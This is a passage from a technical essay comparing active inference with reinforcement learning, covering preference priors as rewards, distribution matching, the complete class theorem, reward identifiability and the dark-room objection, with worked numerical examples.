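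Friston and colleagues anticipate the objection. They write that "it could be said that we have done all the hard work", and accept that the controlled landscape encodes an implicit cost function. They reply that the experimenters have desired states in mind but the agent doesn't. The agent only has to improve its model of what it perceives, so they think it may be a category error to say that it optimises a policy. This describes the agent's computations fairly, but in making this reply they concede that the goal came from outside the agent, as a reward would have.

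Later versions of the task supplied the goal more directly. In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, the car finds its parking place almost immediately "when supplied with a cost-function". *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* notes that the mountain car is normally a learning problem, but its own version assumes that the agent already knows how its world works and only has to infer a policy within a single trial.

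The desired distribution didn't determine the car's behaviour by itself, either. The experimenters also chose a precision, which sets how strongly the agent trusts its expectations about motion. The learned destination was the same in every run, but when they lowered the precision, the car rocked back and forth until it had more than enough momentum before climbing. At a still lower precision it dithered at the bottom of the valley, and at the lowest it failed to overcome gravity. Friston and colleagues compare this with the loss of movement in Parkinson's disease.

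### Matching a distribution instead of maximising

So far the agent has used its preference prior as a list of scores. It can also treat the prior as a target, and try to make the distribution of outcomes match it. Suppose there are two outcomes, A and B, and the preference prior gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The agent gets A with a probability x of its choosing. Its expected log preference is

x ln 0.8 + (1 − x) ln 0.2

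This is a straight line in x that rises from −1.609 at x = 0 to −0.223 at x = 1, so the agent always picks A. Now suppose that the agent minimises the KL divergence from the preference prior:

D = x ln( x / 0.8 ) + (1 − x) ln( (1 − x) / 0.2 )

Always picking A gives a divergence of 0.223. Picking A 80% of the time gives a divergence of zero, which is the lowest possible, so this agent mixes A and B in the ratio of 80 to 20. The two objectives differ by one term:

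D = −E[ ln C(o) ] − H(o)

H(o) is the entropy of the outcomes, and the second agent gives up some expected log preference to get more of it.

Control as inference also produces an 80 to 20 mix here if the prior over actions is even and the log preferences serve as rewards. The results differ if we add a third door that also leads to A. An agent that matches the distribution of outcomes still gets A 80% of the time, however many doors lead there. Control as inference adds the entropy of the actions to the expected reward, so it gives the doors weights of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, and the agent gets A 89% of the time.

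The one-step expected free energy in the first section scores each action separately. An action with a certain outcome has no outcome entropy, so its score is minus the log preference for that outcome, and A has the lowest score. The two objectives therefore agree about such actions, but they disagree about actions with random outcomes. Suppose that the agent can choose A or B for certain, or pull a lever that delivers A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The lever has a divergence of zero, against 0.223 for A and 1.609 for B, so the agent pulls the lever and risks getting B, even though it prefers A and could have had it for certain.

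No fixed rewards for A and B can explain that choice. The expected reward of the lever is an average of the two rewards, so it can't exceed both. If the rewards are equal, the agent is indifferent, and if they differ, it prefers one of the certain outcomes to the lever. An experimenter can therefore test for distribution matching without knowing the agent's preferences.

The inverse temperature β now also affects which action the agent takes. Doubling β turns the preferences of 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.94 and 0.06. The lever's divergence is then 0.054 higher than A's, so the agent takes A. Doubling β would not change the action of an agent that maximises expected log preference.

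Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf (2026), in *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process*, extend this point to tasks with many steps. They describe a policy by its visit frequencies, q(s, a), which are the probabilities at each step that the agent is in state s and does a. Expected reward is linear in these frequencies:

J = Σ q(s, a) r(s, a)

In a standard Markov decision process (MDP), expected reward is linear in how often the agent visits each state, so each visit to a given state is worth the same however many the agent makes. Expected free energy also has a linear part, which contains the preferences, but it subtracts the entropy of the states the agent visits. That entropy is a nonlinear function of the visit frequencies, so the value of one more visit depends on how many the agent already makes. Problems of this type are called convex MDPs, and they have no single value function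 that holds for every policy.

They do have a local reward, which is the slope of the objective at the agent's current policy. If the agent can see the state, the local reward for arriving in s comes to

r_q(s) = ln C(s) − ln q(s) − 1

where q(s) is how often the agent currently arrives there. The term −ln q(s) is large for states that it rarely visits. In the example with two outcomes, the local rewards are as follows:

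| How often the agent currently gets A | Local reward for A | Local reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.53 | −1.92 |
| 80% | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 95% | −1.17 | 0.39 |

An agent that goes to A half the time should go there more often, and one that goes 95% of the time should go less often. The two rewards are equal only at 80%. An ordinary maximiser would go to A every time if its rewards were fixed at the values in the first row, and would be indifferent between all mixes if they were fixed at those in the second.

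The local reward does make it possible to use a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Milosevic and colleagues compute the reward for the current policy, use the algorithm to improve the policy, recompute the reward, and repeat. They prove that the expected free energy of the best policy found so far approaches the minimum, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to one over the number of rounds. The proof requires the agent's model of the world to stay fixed. If the agent refits the model to data from its own policy, and the refitted model varies smoothly with the policy, they prove only that there is a policy that another round of refitting and improvement would leave unchanged. They do not prove that the agent ever reaches such a policy.

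In a test on a 5-by-5 grid, the agent preferred squares closer to a goal. Its planned visits stayed spread across the grid, while a reinforcement learning agent with the same preferences and an entropy bonus on its actions went more or less straight to the goal. The difference therefore comes from the entropy of the visited states.

A second test used a slippery 10-by-10 grid in which the agents had to learn the transitions. Their agent learned faster than the three other kinds, and the one that sought only reward barely improved on its starting model. We can learn little about reinforcement learning from that comparison, because the experimenters made every observation equally preferred, so the reward was the same everywhere and the reward-seeking agent had nothing to pursue.

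### When active inference maximises reward

The sharper the preference prior, the less the entropy matters. With C proportional to exp(βr), the divergence becomes

D = −β E[r] − H + constant

Dividing the objective by β leaves the expected reward plus H/β, where H is the entropy. With N possible outcomes, the entropy is at most ln N, so the agent never gives up more than (ln N)/β of expected reward. In a choice between rewards of 1 and 0, an agent that matches distributions takes the better option 73% of the time with β = 1 and 99.3% with β = 5.

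Da Costa and colleagues prove that, as β grows without limit, the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward of any sequence. If several sequences tie for the highest reward, the agent picks the one that leads to the most varied future states, which they describe as keeping options open. The proof covers tasks with a finite number of steps in which the agent knows the transition probabilities and the rewards. If the agent can't see the state, it must also infer its beliefs exactly, and it breaks ties by weighing the variety of future states against how ambiguous its observations will be.

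In the limit of infinite β, the agent's prior gives zero probability to every outcome except the best. Any plan that risks a lesser outcome then has infinite divergence, so the agent can't rank two such plans. The theorem avoids this by taking the best plan at each finite β and following it as β grows, which preserves the ranking of lesser outcomes.

The best sequence of actions is not always the best policy. In the standard scheme, the agent lists every sequence of actions up to its planning horizon and weights each one by exp(−G). It then adds up the weights of the sequences that start with the same action and takes the action with the largest total. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the sharp limit this maximises reward for a horizon of one step, but show that the guarantee doesn't extend to longer horizons.

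Suppose one door leads to a cracker worth 0.6, and the other leads to a room with two buttons and a lamp that lights red or green with even odds. If the lamp is red, the left button delivers bread worth 1 and the right button delivers nothing. If it is green, the buttons are swapped. An agent that compares fixed sequences of actions never considers looking at the lamp before choosing a button. It finds that "lamp room, then left button" and "lamp room, then right button" each get the bread half the time, so each is worth 0.5. With a sharp preference prior, it therefore takes the cracker.

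The recursive scheme, known as sophisticated inference, starts from the end. It first finds the best button for each colour of lamp, and only then scores the doors, assuming that the agent will press the right button when it gets there. The lamp room is now worth 1 and the agent goes in. In general, the expected free energy of an action is the divergence at the next step plus the average expected free energy of the best action after that:

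G(a | s) = D( next state ‖ preferences ) + E[ G( best next action | next state ) ]

Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the sharp limit the recursive scheme is the same as backward induction, so it maximises reward over any finite horizon. They infer from their theorems, without running a comparison, that it will "vastly outperform" the standard scheme on most reward tasks. They also point out that practical versions use approximate beliefs, so how much reward these versions collect depends on how good the approximation is.

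This is a shared optimum, as defined in the previous section, with checkable conditions. Those conditions also remove most of what was distinctive about the agent, because where the theorems guarantee the highest reward, its preference for varied outcomes only breaks ties. Active inference can depart from reward maximisation only where β is moderate, the horizon is too long for the standard scheme, or the agent's beliefs are inexact.

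### One goal, four preference priors

In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) tested how much the choice of prior matters when the goal stays the same. Their agents started in the top left corner of a 3-by-3 grid and had to reach the bottom right corner in four moves. The agents could see where they were, but had to learn what their actions did. Of the 256 possible sequences of four moves, six reach the goal.

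The experimenters varied how concentrated the agent's preference was and whether it used goal shaping. A hard preference puts nearly all the probability on one square, while a soft preference spreads it according to distance from the target. Without goal shaping, the agent has the same preference prior at every step, centred on the final corner. With goal shaping, it has a different prior for each step, and together these trace a path to the corner. Ten agents of each kind ran for 200 episodes.

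| Preference prior | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard, with goal shaping | All ten agents reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards |
| Soft, with goal shaping | Learned more slowly, with occasional failures after the main learning phase |
| Soft, without goal shaping | Learned more slowly still, with a steep drop in success around episode 50, then at least 60% success in most episodes |
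| Hard, without goal shaping | Much the same, with a smaller drop but slightly fewer successes overall |

The agents with shaped goals settled on a single path and learned less about the rest of the grid, while the others found all six paths. Torresan and colleagues suggest that finding all six might help those agents if something blocked one, but they did not test this.

The agents without shaping also sometimes gave some sequences that miss the goal a higher probability than some that reach it. The divergence from the preference prior caused this. An agent that has rarely tried a sequence spreads its prediction of where the sequence leads over many squares. A spread-out prediction diverges less from a sharp preference for the corner than a confident prediction of some other square does.

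An example with invented numbers shows how this can favour the wrong plan. Suppose the preference prior gives 0.92 to the corner and 0.01 to each of the other eight squares. A familiar path passes through three other squares before reaching the corner, and the agent predicts each step with certainty. The divergence from the prior is 4.61 for each of those three squares and 0.08 for the corner, or 13.9 in total. If the agent has no idea where an unfamiliar sequence leads, it predicts all nine squares with equal probability at each of the four steps. The divergence is then 1.91 per step, or 7.6 in total, so the agent chooses the unfamiliar sequence. If it scored the same predictions by expected log preference, the unfamiliar sequence would get −16.4 and the familiar path −13.9, and it would choose the familiar path.

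Two things kept the agents from failing more often. First, they also scored each sequence by how well it fitted their beliefs and observations, which counted against unfamiliar ones. Second, they chose each move by adding up the probabilities of all the sequences in which it came next, so the six good sequences together could outweigh a bad one. Torresan and colleagues also see a benefit in the agents' attraction to unfamiliar sequences, since following them teaches an agent where they lead. This gives the agent a second source of exploration, besides the terms in expected free energy that reward information directly.

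Torresan and colleagues argue that specifying a preference prior "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function". Hard preferences are like sparse rewards, which an agent receives only at the goal, and soft preferences are like dense rewards, which guide it along the way. They compare goal shaping to reward shaping. They note that larger active inference systems often take the reward from a standard benchmark, include it in the agent's observations and specify a preference for high values.

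They are right that someone has to decide which squares are good, how good they are and whether to mark out a route, and that a poor decision does damage in either theory. But the comparison with reward shaping only partly holds, because potential-based shaping would have left all six paths optimal, whereas a hard preference for one particular square at each step leaves only one. Choosing the same numbers also does not guarantee the same behaviour, because the agent is attracted to unfamiliar sequences only when it uses those numbers as a distribution to match.

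### Preferences that the agent learns

Defenders of active inference reply that a preference prior is a more natural way to specify a goal, and that an agent can learn it. Friston and colleagues note that an organism has to stay within a limited range of states to remain what it is, as a fish has to stay in water. On this view, an organism's preferred observations are the ones typical of its kind, and nobody has to supply rewards. The agent treats any reward signal as another observation.

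De Vries argues for writing rewards as prior beliefs on engineering grounds. In standard reinforcement learning, a person has to design the reward, which is notoriously hard to get right for all the conditions a robot will meet. The agent also doesn't infer the reward, so it has no principled way to handle uncertainty about whether the reward is correct. In active inference, preferences are part of the generative model, and the agent can learn their parameters from experience in the same way it learns the rest of the model.

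Stating a goal as a preference over observations can make it easier to write down, but doesn't change what the agent does. A designer can ask for a room temperature between 19 and 21 degrees without knowing which hidden states produce it. But the logarithm of that preference is a reward on temperature readings, which a reinforcement learning agent could maximise.

An agent can learn where the rewards are, as any reinforcement learner does, or it can learn the preferences that determine what counts as rewarding. Da Costa and colleagues describe a common method for the first, in which the designer decides which observations are rewarding and the agent counts how often each state produces them. Learning preferences would mean updating C, which Da Costa and colleagues allow for. Torresan and colleagues mention a way to do this but leave it to future work. They say that active inference agents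 in general can't learn what they should do, though they cite two exceptions.

De Vries also assumes, in the rest of the paper, that a practitioner specifies the preference model. The long-term hope is that engineers will need to specify only high-level aims, such as the states a cleaning robot should bring about, and that the robot will learn the rest of its model. De Vries describes the engineering case for active inference as "largely unvalidated". Reinforcement learning also has methods for learning goals, such as inferring rewards from behaviour, so the ability to learn goals wouldn't distinguish the two theories.

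An agent that learns its preferences from experience also needs the right experience. If it comes to prefer whatever it observes most often, a robot that spends its first week stuck in a corner will learn to prefer the corner. The mountain car learned its expectations from experience, and it came to climb the hill because the experimenters had built a landscape in which everything ended up at the top.

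For animals, evolution could set the preferences instead of experimenters, and the preferences would then be a fact about the species that researchers could measure. If the researchers record how often an animal visits each place and call those frequencies its preference prior, distribution matching reproduces the record with zero divergence, whatever the animal did. The theory rules out some behaviour once the researchers keep that prior fixed and make one of the places harder to reach. An animal that matches its prior should then visit the places at the frequencies that minimise the divergence in the new layout, and the researchers can calculate those frequencies before they let the animal in.

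## How free choices of prior and loss let almost any behaviour fit

If researchers can choose an agent's prior after watching it act, they can usually find one that makes its behaviour optimal. Many proponents of active inference see this as a strength, and cite Abraham Wald's complete class theorem from the 1940s in support. The theorem covers less than they often suggest. But if researchers can choose the loss as well as the prior, almost any behaviour will fit.

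### What Wald's theorem excludes

In the earlier example of two unlabelled doors, a sniff points the agent to the pantry 80% of the time, whichever side the pantry is on. The agent loses 1 if it picks the wrong door and 0 otherwise. A decision rule assigns a door to each result of the sniff. A rule's risk is its average loss for a given position of the pantry, so each rule has two risks.

| Rule | Risk if the pantry is on the left | Risk if the pantry is on the right |
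|---|---|---|
| Follow the smell | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Always go left | 0 | 1 |
| Always go right | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Do the opposite of what the smell suggests | 0.8 | 0.8 |

One rule dominates another if its risk is never higher and is sometimes lower. Following the smell dominates the last two rules in the table. Statisticians call a rule admissible if no other rule dominates it. The first three rules in the table are admissible.

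Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) state the theorem and its conditions in *Bayes with No Shame*. The modeller first fixes the loss and the probability of each observation in each state. Under some technical assumptions, every admissible rule then minimises expected loss for some prior, or is the limit of a sequence of rules that do.

With two states, we can see why from a graph. Plot each rule as a point, with its two risks as coordinates. An agent can choose between two rules by tossing a weighted coin, which gives it any point on the line between them, so the attainable points form a region without dents. The admissible rules lie on its lower left edge. At any point on that edge, we can draw a line that touches the region without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the prior. The line through "always go left" and "follow the smell" corresponds to a probability of 0.8 that the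 pantry is on the left. An agent with that prior ends up at even odds when it smells nothing, so it is indifferent between the two rules.

No prior makes it best to do the opposite of what the smell suggests, because that rule has an expected loss of 0.8 for every prior, while following the smell has an expected loss of only 0.2. The theorem can also exclude rules that look sensible. Polson and Zantedeschi's example is a forecaster who sees S heads in n tosses of a biased coin and gives S/n as the probability of heads on the next toss. This forecast approaches the true probability as the number of tosses grows. The forecaster's loss is minus the log of the probability given to the actual result. After three heads in three tosses, the forecast is 100%, so the loss would be infinite if the next toss were a tail. Any coin that can land both ways can produce this sequence, so the rule has infinite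 risk for every such coin. The forecast (S + ½)/(n + 1), which is 87.5% after three heads, has finite risk and dominates S/n. This argument against S/n doesn't apply if the loss can't become infinite.

*What is value* requires the rule to be admissible. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) omits this condition and describes the theorem as showing that, for any pair of behaviours and preferences, some prior makes the behaviour optimal. *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* also applies the theorem to "any behavior", to explain how pathological behaviour can make sense to the person who engages in it. *Testable or bust* (Miłkowski and Litwin, 2022) notes that this reading may be wrong and credits the philosopher Matteo Colombo with the correction.

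The agent that does the opposite of what it smells is a counterexample to the broader reading, as long as "prior" means only the agent's initial belief about the pantry. Its behaviour can be optimal if it also falsely believes that bread smells stronger at the wrong door. Active inference researchers often use "prior beliefs" to cover the whole generative model, which includes beliefs about smells. Even in that sense, if the agent loses 2 by opening neither door, no belief about pantries or smells will make it stay where it is. But a modeller who can also choose the loss can make every option equally good, and then every rule is optimal.

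Wald didn't think anybody had to hold these priors. *Why the Decision-Theoretic Perspective Misrepresents Frequentist Inference* (Spanos, 2016) quotes his 1939 explanation that such a prior is hypothetical, and that he introduced it because it "proves to be useful in deducing certain theorems". The theorem guarantees that a suitable prior exists mathematically, but this is not evidence that the agent has it.

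### Telling beliefs from stakes

After an observation x, an agent that minimises expected loss picks the action a with the smallest value of

Σ π(θ) · L(θ, a) · p(x | θ)

where θ is the state, π its prior probability and L the loss. The prior and the loss appear only as a product. If we multiply the prior probability of a state by 3 and divide its losses by 3, the agent's choices stay the same.

Suppose a pantry is either on the left, where it would hold rye bread, or on the right, where it would hold white bread. One agent thinks the two positions are equally likely but likes rye three times as much as white, so it loses 3 by missing a pantry on the left and 1 by missing one on the right. Another likes both breads equally but gives the left a probability of 0.75. For both agents, prior times loss is three times as large for the left as for the right, so both go left unless the evidence favours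 the right by more than 3 to 1. They will agree after every sniff, however reliable their noses are.

An experimenter can tell the two agents apart by changing the payoffs, but not every change works. If a pantry on the right held three white loaves instead of one, and three loaves were worth three times as much as one, the ratio would drop to 1 to 1 for both agents. Replacing the rye with white bread does distinguish them, because the agent that likes rye then has equal losses and a ratio of 1 to 1, while the other stays at 3 to 1. If a faint smell then favours the right by 2 to 1, the agent that likes rye goes right and the other goes left. This assumes that a white loaf is worth the same to the agent wherever it finds it.

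The experimenter can also measure the agent's beliefs separately by offering it a choice between two tickets, one that wins a raisin if the pantry is on the left and one that wins a raisin if a ball drawn from an urn is red. The agent that likes rye switches to the urn ticket when more than half of the balls are red, and the other agent switches when more than three quarters are. Taste in bread doesn't affect this choice, because the prize is a raisin either way. A third method is to let both agents watch a hundred trials in which the pantry is on the left half the time. This should change the choices of the agent that had expected it there more often, but not those of the agent that likes rye.

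Whether a behaviour is explained by a prior or a loss can matter in therapy. Someone who crosses the road to avoid every dog may overestimate the chance of a bite, or may estimate it correctly and dread bites more than other people do. *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* suggests asking which prior beliefs would make the patient's behaviour optimal. A therapist could find such a belief in both cases, but only in the first does the patient have a mistaken belief to correct.

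*What is value* accepts that different pairs of priors and losses can produce the same decisions. Its solution is to absorb the losses into prior beliefs about how the agent will move from one state to the next, just as a reward becomes a preference prior. That leaves one quantity to estimate instead of two, but this quantity combines what the agent believes with what it wants, so it can't be checked with the raisin test. Using prior beliefs this way also allows more behaviour. The paper notes that they can specify circular movements, such as those in walking and writing, which no value function over states can. A reinforcement learning agent could still learn to go round in circles if its reward depended on its moves as well as its position.

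### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour, has the same problem. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described all the rewards for which an observed policy is optimal in a known MDP. A reward qualifies if, in every state, the agent's action leads on average to next states at least as valuable as any other action would, where a state's value is the reward that the observed policy earns from there. A reward of zero everywhere always qualifies, because it makes all actions equally good. Ng and Russell therefore looked for rewards that made the observed actions better than the alternatives by a wide margin and that were zero in most states.

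They also assumed that the agent plans perfectly. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped this assumption in 2018. They divided an agent into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy, and showed that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. For example, an agent that goes left to the bread may like bread and choose well. It may also hate bread and always choose the option it likes least, or want nothing and go left by reflex.

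A strange explanation of an agent's behaviour can be about as simple as the sensible one. To turn the agent that likes bread into the one that hates it, we only need to put a minus sign in front of the reward and another in the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that strange explanations of this kind, written as computer programs, are about as short as the shortest explanation of the same behaviour. They concluded that an observer has to make assumptions about the agent's goals or rationality that behaviour alone can't justify.

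An experimenter can easily separate some of these explanations by swapping the rooms. The agent with the reflex will then walk into the hall, while the other two will go to the bread. Those two will also behave alike in every other experiment, so their explanations are equivalent for predicting behaviour. The difference matters only to someone who wants to help the agent and has to decide whether to give it bread.

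Skalse and colleagues worked out what remains unknown even when the observer knows how the agent chooses. An observer who sees only which actions are best can't rule out any reward that makes the same actions best. Even an observer who knows the exact choice probabilities of an agent with exponential noise can't detect potential-based shaping, or a trade of reward between next states like the one with the red and green lamps. A judge's comparisons of recorded whole episodes can reveal how much red is worth relative to green, because each recording shows which lamp lit up.

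### Why a surprise-minimiser doesn't sit in the dark

The best-known dispute about free priors in active inference concerns a dark room. The objection has four steps:

1. An agent acts only to minimise the surprise of its observations.
2. Nothing is less surprising than a dark, silent room in which nothing happens.
3. Agents can usually find such a room and stay in it.
4. They should therefore do so.

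Most animals don't, so at least one of the first three steps must be wrong. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem*, discuss the objection as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Friston rejects the second step, because surprise depends on the agent's model m as well as on what it observes:

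average surprise = H(o) + D( o ‖ m )

H(o) is the entropy of the agent's observations, and the second term is the divergence of their actual frequencies from those the model predicts. In a dark room the entropy is zero, but the divergence may be large.

Suppose an agent's model gives darkness a probability of 1% and divides the other 99% equally between four street scenes. In a dark room, its average surprise is 4.61. In a street where it sees the four scenes equally often, the entropy is 1.39 and the divergence is 0.01, so its average surprise is only 1.40 and it does better outside. If the model instead gives darkness 90%, the average surprise is 0.11 in the dark room and 3.69 in the street, so the agent stays in. Friston accepts this and points out that some animals have evolved to live in caves. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* calls the dark-room problem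 a misunderstanding of what "surprise" means.

The definition answers the objection, but it also lets the theory fit either behaviour. In this example the agent stays in if its model assigns darkness a probability above 20%, and leaves if the probability is lower. Thornton objects to this freedom. The claim that the agent minimises surprise is true by definition if the agent can interpret its sensations in any way. Without any interpretation, the claim has content but implies that agents behave very stupidly.

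Thornton imagines four robots that film football matches. All four minimise surprise and see a pink blob in the corner of the picture. The first expects colours to come from light falling on solid objects, so it moves around to get a sharper view of the blob and crashes into a barrier. The second takes its expectations from the picture itself, finds nothing unusual and does nothing. The third expects to see texture, wanders off and settles in front of a tartan flag. The fourth understands football, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

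Friston replies that selection narrows the choice, because one model has the lowest average free energy in a given environment and evolution or the robots' designer would select it. Clark objects that many different animals live in the same wood, so it isn't clear what the best model would be. Selection can also change the model and the behaviour together. A creature that expects only darkness and sits in a dark corner has an average surprise of zero, which no other creature can beat. In most woods it would starve, but we know that from facts about food and metabolism that any biologist would use. Friston admits that part of his argument, that dark-room agents "can only exist if they can exist", is a deliberate tautology, and he compares it with explaining an animal's survival by its fitness.

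Sun and Firestone (2020) revive the dark room objection to predictive processing in *The Dark Room Problem*, and first consider some simpler answers. An animal in a dark room would get hungry, but as Klein (2018) argued in *What do predictive coders want?*, hunger that grows steadily until death is easy to predict. Exploring could reduce an agent's prediction errors in the long run, but this doesn't obviously explain why people ride rollercoasters or give to charity. Friston's answer, that people expect not to stay in dark rooms, does work.

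Sun and Firestone argue that this answer is either false or trivial. It is false if people don't make predictions about how long they will stay in dark rooms. If they do, and make such predictions about everything else they do, then they dance because they predicted that they wouldn't stand still. The answer is then trivial, because no behaviour could count against the theory. Sun and Firestone compare this with a dispute in the 1950s about B. F. Skinner's theory that reinforcement explains behaviour. Skinner said that people who talk to themselves when nobody is there to reward them are reinforcing themselves. Noam Chomsky replied that "reinforcement" then no longer explained anything.

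They also ask why a thirsty person should act at all. The person predicts drinking but isn't drinking, and could remove this error by dropping the prediction, which may be easier than finding water. People do go without water during a religious fast, or when they learn that the supply is unsafe, which is hard to explain if the prediction can't be revised. If we add an exception for each case, the prediction becomes a description of what people do.

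Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, answer that some predictions have high precision, which makes the agent act on them instead of revising them. Predictions about the state of the body have high precision from birth, while others acquire it through habit or from parents and peers. The ranking isn't fixed, so a hunger striker's political commitment can outweigh the prediction of a full stomach. This is a possible mechanism, but precision is another free choice. Unless researchers measure it separately, they can set the precision of the full-stomach prediction high in people who eat and low in people who don't.

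In the most specific reply, *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue that an agent that minimises free energy over a long horizon has to minimise expected free energy, which rewards information gain. The agent therefore leaves the dark room to learn about the world, even if its errors increase for a while. They say this makes testable predictions about where people look, what biases they acquire as they learn, and how they learn from rewards. Different versions of expected free energy also predict different behaviour, so experiments could show which best describes an agent.

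This answer is better than Friston's because it rules out some behaviour once we know the agent's preferences and beliefs. An agent that has no preference between two rooms, and is uncertain only about what it can see from one of them, must go to that one. But if we don't know its beliefs, we can explain an agent that stays where it is by assuming that it thinks it already knows the view. Seth and colleagues doubt that their approach will explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail. They don't regard this as a failure, because they consider the free energy principle "a framework, not a testable hypothesis in and of itself".

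### Models of things that don't exist

Miłkowski and Litwin borrow a distinction between two ways a theory can fail from Niels Taatgen, who works on computer models of the mind. A theory can fail to predict something that happens, or it can allow models of things that can't happen. They think the second failure is more serious. Supporters can often deal with a counterexample by adding something to the theory, but a theory that could have predicted anything carries no information.

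Their main example is the anatomy of vision. In 2019 Paul Badcock, Karl Friston and others explained why the brain has one pathway for what an object is and another for where it is. An object's identity and position are statistically independent, so it is efficient to represent them separately. In 2021 David Pitcher and Leslie Ungerleider presented evidence for a third pathway, which handles moving faces and bodies. One could add "who" to "what" and "where" and explain three pathways just as easily. So before 2021 the theory had explained a two-pathway anatomy that the brain turned out not to have.

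The third pathway also counts against the explanation. It handles faces, as the "what" pathway does, and in some patients it still responds to them after damage to the "what" pathway's face areas. The two pathways therefore don't divide the visual world into independent parts. The sense of smell doesn't fit either, since one of its two pathways is for sensing the environment and the other is for finding a mate.

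Miłkowski and Litwin find the same flexibility in explanations of behaviour, and blame how researchers use the complete class theorem. With a suitable prior and loss, any decision is rational. Self-deception, for instance, becomes correct inference from an unusual prior, and the difference between believing something and wanting it to be true disappears. Researchers can also choose the time scale, so behaviour that looks like a mistake today may be optimal over a lifetime.

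How easily evidence could count against predictive processing depends on the version. The hierarchical version requires particular kinds of neurons and connections between levels of the brain, which researchers can look for. The more general version requires only that an agent predicts its input and corrects its errors. A female cricket that walks towards a male's song might be a counterexample, since she probably doesn't need a model of the world to do this. But a defender can relabel the signals from her ears as prediction errors, and the signals that adjust her hearing as predictions.

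The vision example shows that researchers fitted an explanation to the accepted anatomy and could easily have fitted one to a different anatomy. It doesn't establish the stronger claim that predictive processing can model any phenomenon, including impossible ones, because Miłkowski and Litwin don't model an impossible phenomenon. They also leave the free energy principle out of their argument, since one can accept predictive processing without it.

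### Testing the principle or testing the model

Defenders of the free energy principle often reply that it is mathematics, and that only specific models of how an agent perceives and acts can be tested. Friston compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which doesn't by itself describe a planet's path.

The comparison is good, but physicists leave much less open when they apply the principle of least action. To calculate a planet's orbit, they need its kinetic and potential energy. These depend on masses that they can measure in other ways and on a law of gravity that is the same for every planet, so the calculated orbit can turn out wrong. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly more than Newton's law predicted. Physicists eventually replaced the law and kept the principle. In active inference, the generative model takes the place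 of the law of gravity. If researchers choose a new model for each animal and each task, an unexpected observation can't count against it the way Mercury's orbit counted against Newton's law.

The defence therefore protects the principle from refutation, but if a failed model of eye movements isn't evidence against the principle, then a successful one isn't evidence for it either. The principle alone also can't explain why animals leave dark rooms. That takes a model with particular priors, and we can ask where those priors came from.

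Mathematical results that cover whole classes of systems have the same limitation. *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* (2022) uses the complete class theorem to argue that any neural network in a certain class implicitly performs active inference when it minimises its cost function. The result applies to every network in the class, so it can't explain why two of them behave differently. Explaining that requires knowing each network's cost function and the priors it corresponds to.

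Tanabe (2026), in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, points out that we can rewrite a system's surprise as free energy without showing that the system has a model of the world or updates any beliefs. Tanabe compares two networks of three nodes, in which each node copies a node correctly 75% of the time. In one network, the nodes copy each other in a ring. In the other, two nodes copy each other and the third copies itself. If all three nodes are on, both networks have the same probabilities for every next state, and so the same expected free energy under any shared preferences. We can still tell them apart by turning off every node except the one that copies itself. It will probably stay on, whereas the corresponding node in the ring will probably turn off and the node that copies it will probably turn on.

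*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* is more pessimistic, arguing that we can't tell whether such a description fits what goes on inside an agent, because the agent's internal states are hidden by definition. But it also mentions that neuroscientists can infer or observe those states using brain imaging and invasive procedures. Klein, in a reply to Sun and Firestone, also wants researchers to look beyond behaviour. A theory that matches everything an animal does may still be wrong about how the animal does it. Even if a model's priors fit perfectly, the model is wrong if it needs more space, time or energy than the brain has.

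Seth and colleagues suggest judging the principle by how many testable hypotheses it generates. This is reasonable if we count only hypotheses that researchers stated before seeing the data and that don't also follow from rival theories. In 2012 Friston set a more demanding standard. He said he would look for a better model if, within "a few years", there were no plausible accounts of perception, attention, planning and several other faculties based on free energy alone.

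### Keeping the prior fixed

To make a model testable again, researchers have to restrict their choice of prior or loss before they see the behaviour. In the dark-room case, an experimenter could raise one group of mice in dim cages and another in bright ones, and record how much of the time each group is in darkness. The experimenter would then use these frequencies as the groups' priors to predict, before the test, how long each group should stay in a dark box. If both groups stay equally long, the priors they learned from experience don't explain their behaviour. A defender of the model might say that mice have an innate expectation of darkness that outweighs what they learn. That may well be true, but the defender should then estimate the strength of that expectation from this experiment and use the same value in the next one.

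When researchers can measure the prior directly, as with the raisin tickets, they can put the measured value into the model and estimate only the losses from the agent's choices. Otherwise, they can estimate the prior from the first few tasks and keep it fixed for the rest. Miłkowski and Litwin also ask modellers to specify exactly what they want to explain and to compare their model with alternatives.

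Fitting a model to false data is a simple way to find out how much freedom is left. The earlier agent picked option A 73% of the time with the original payoffs, 88% with doubled payoffs and 95% with tripled ones. A shuffled record could show it picking A 95% of the time with the original payoffs, 73% with doubled and 88% with tripled. A model with a separate prior for each condition fits both records perfectly, so its fit to the real one is no evidence for it. A model with a single prior, a fixed temperature and rewards proportional to payoffs fits only the real record.

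## Control as inference: choosing actions by conditioning on success

Once a modeller fixes the reward, the temperature and the prior over actions, control as inference gives a definite probability for every action. But the method has two versions, which diverge in the derivation for tasks with several steps and can disagree sharply when an action has an uncertain outcome. Conditioning on success changes the agent's beliefs about everything, including chance events, in one version, but only its choice of actions in the other.

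### From the optimality variable to the soft Bellman equation

Levine gives every step t its own optimality variable:

p(O_t = yes | s_t, a_t) = exp( r(s_t, a_t) )

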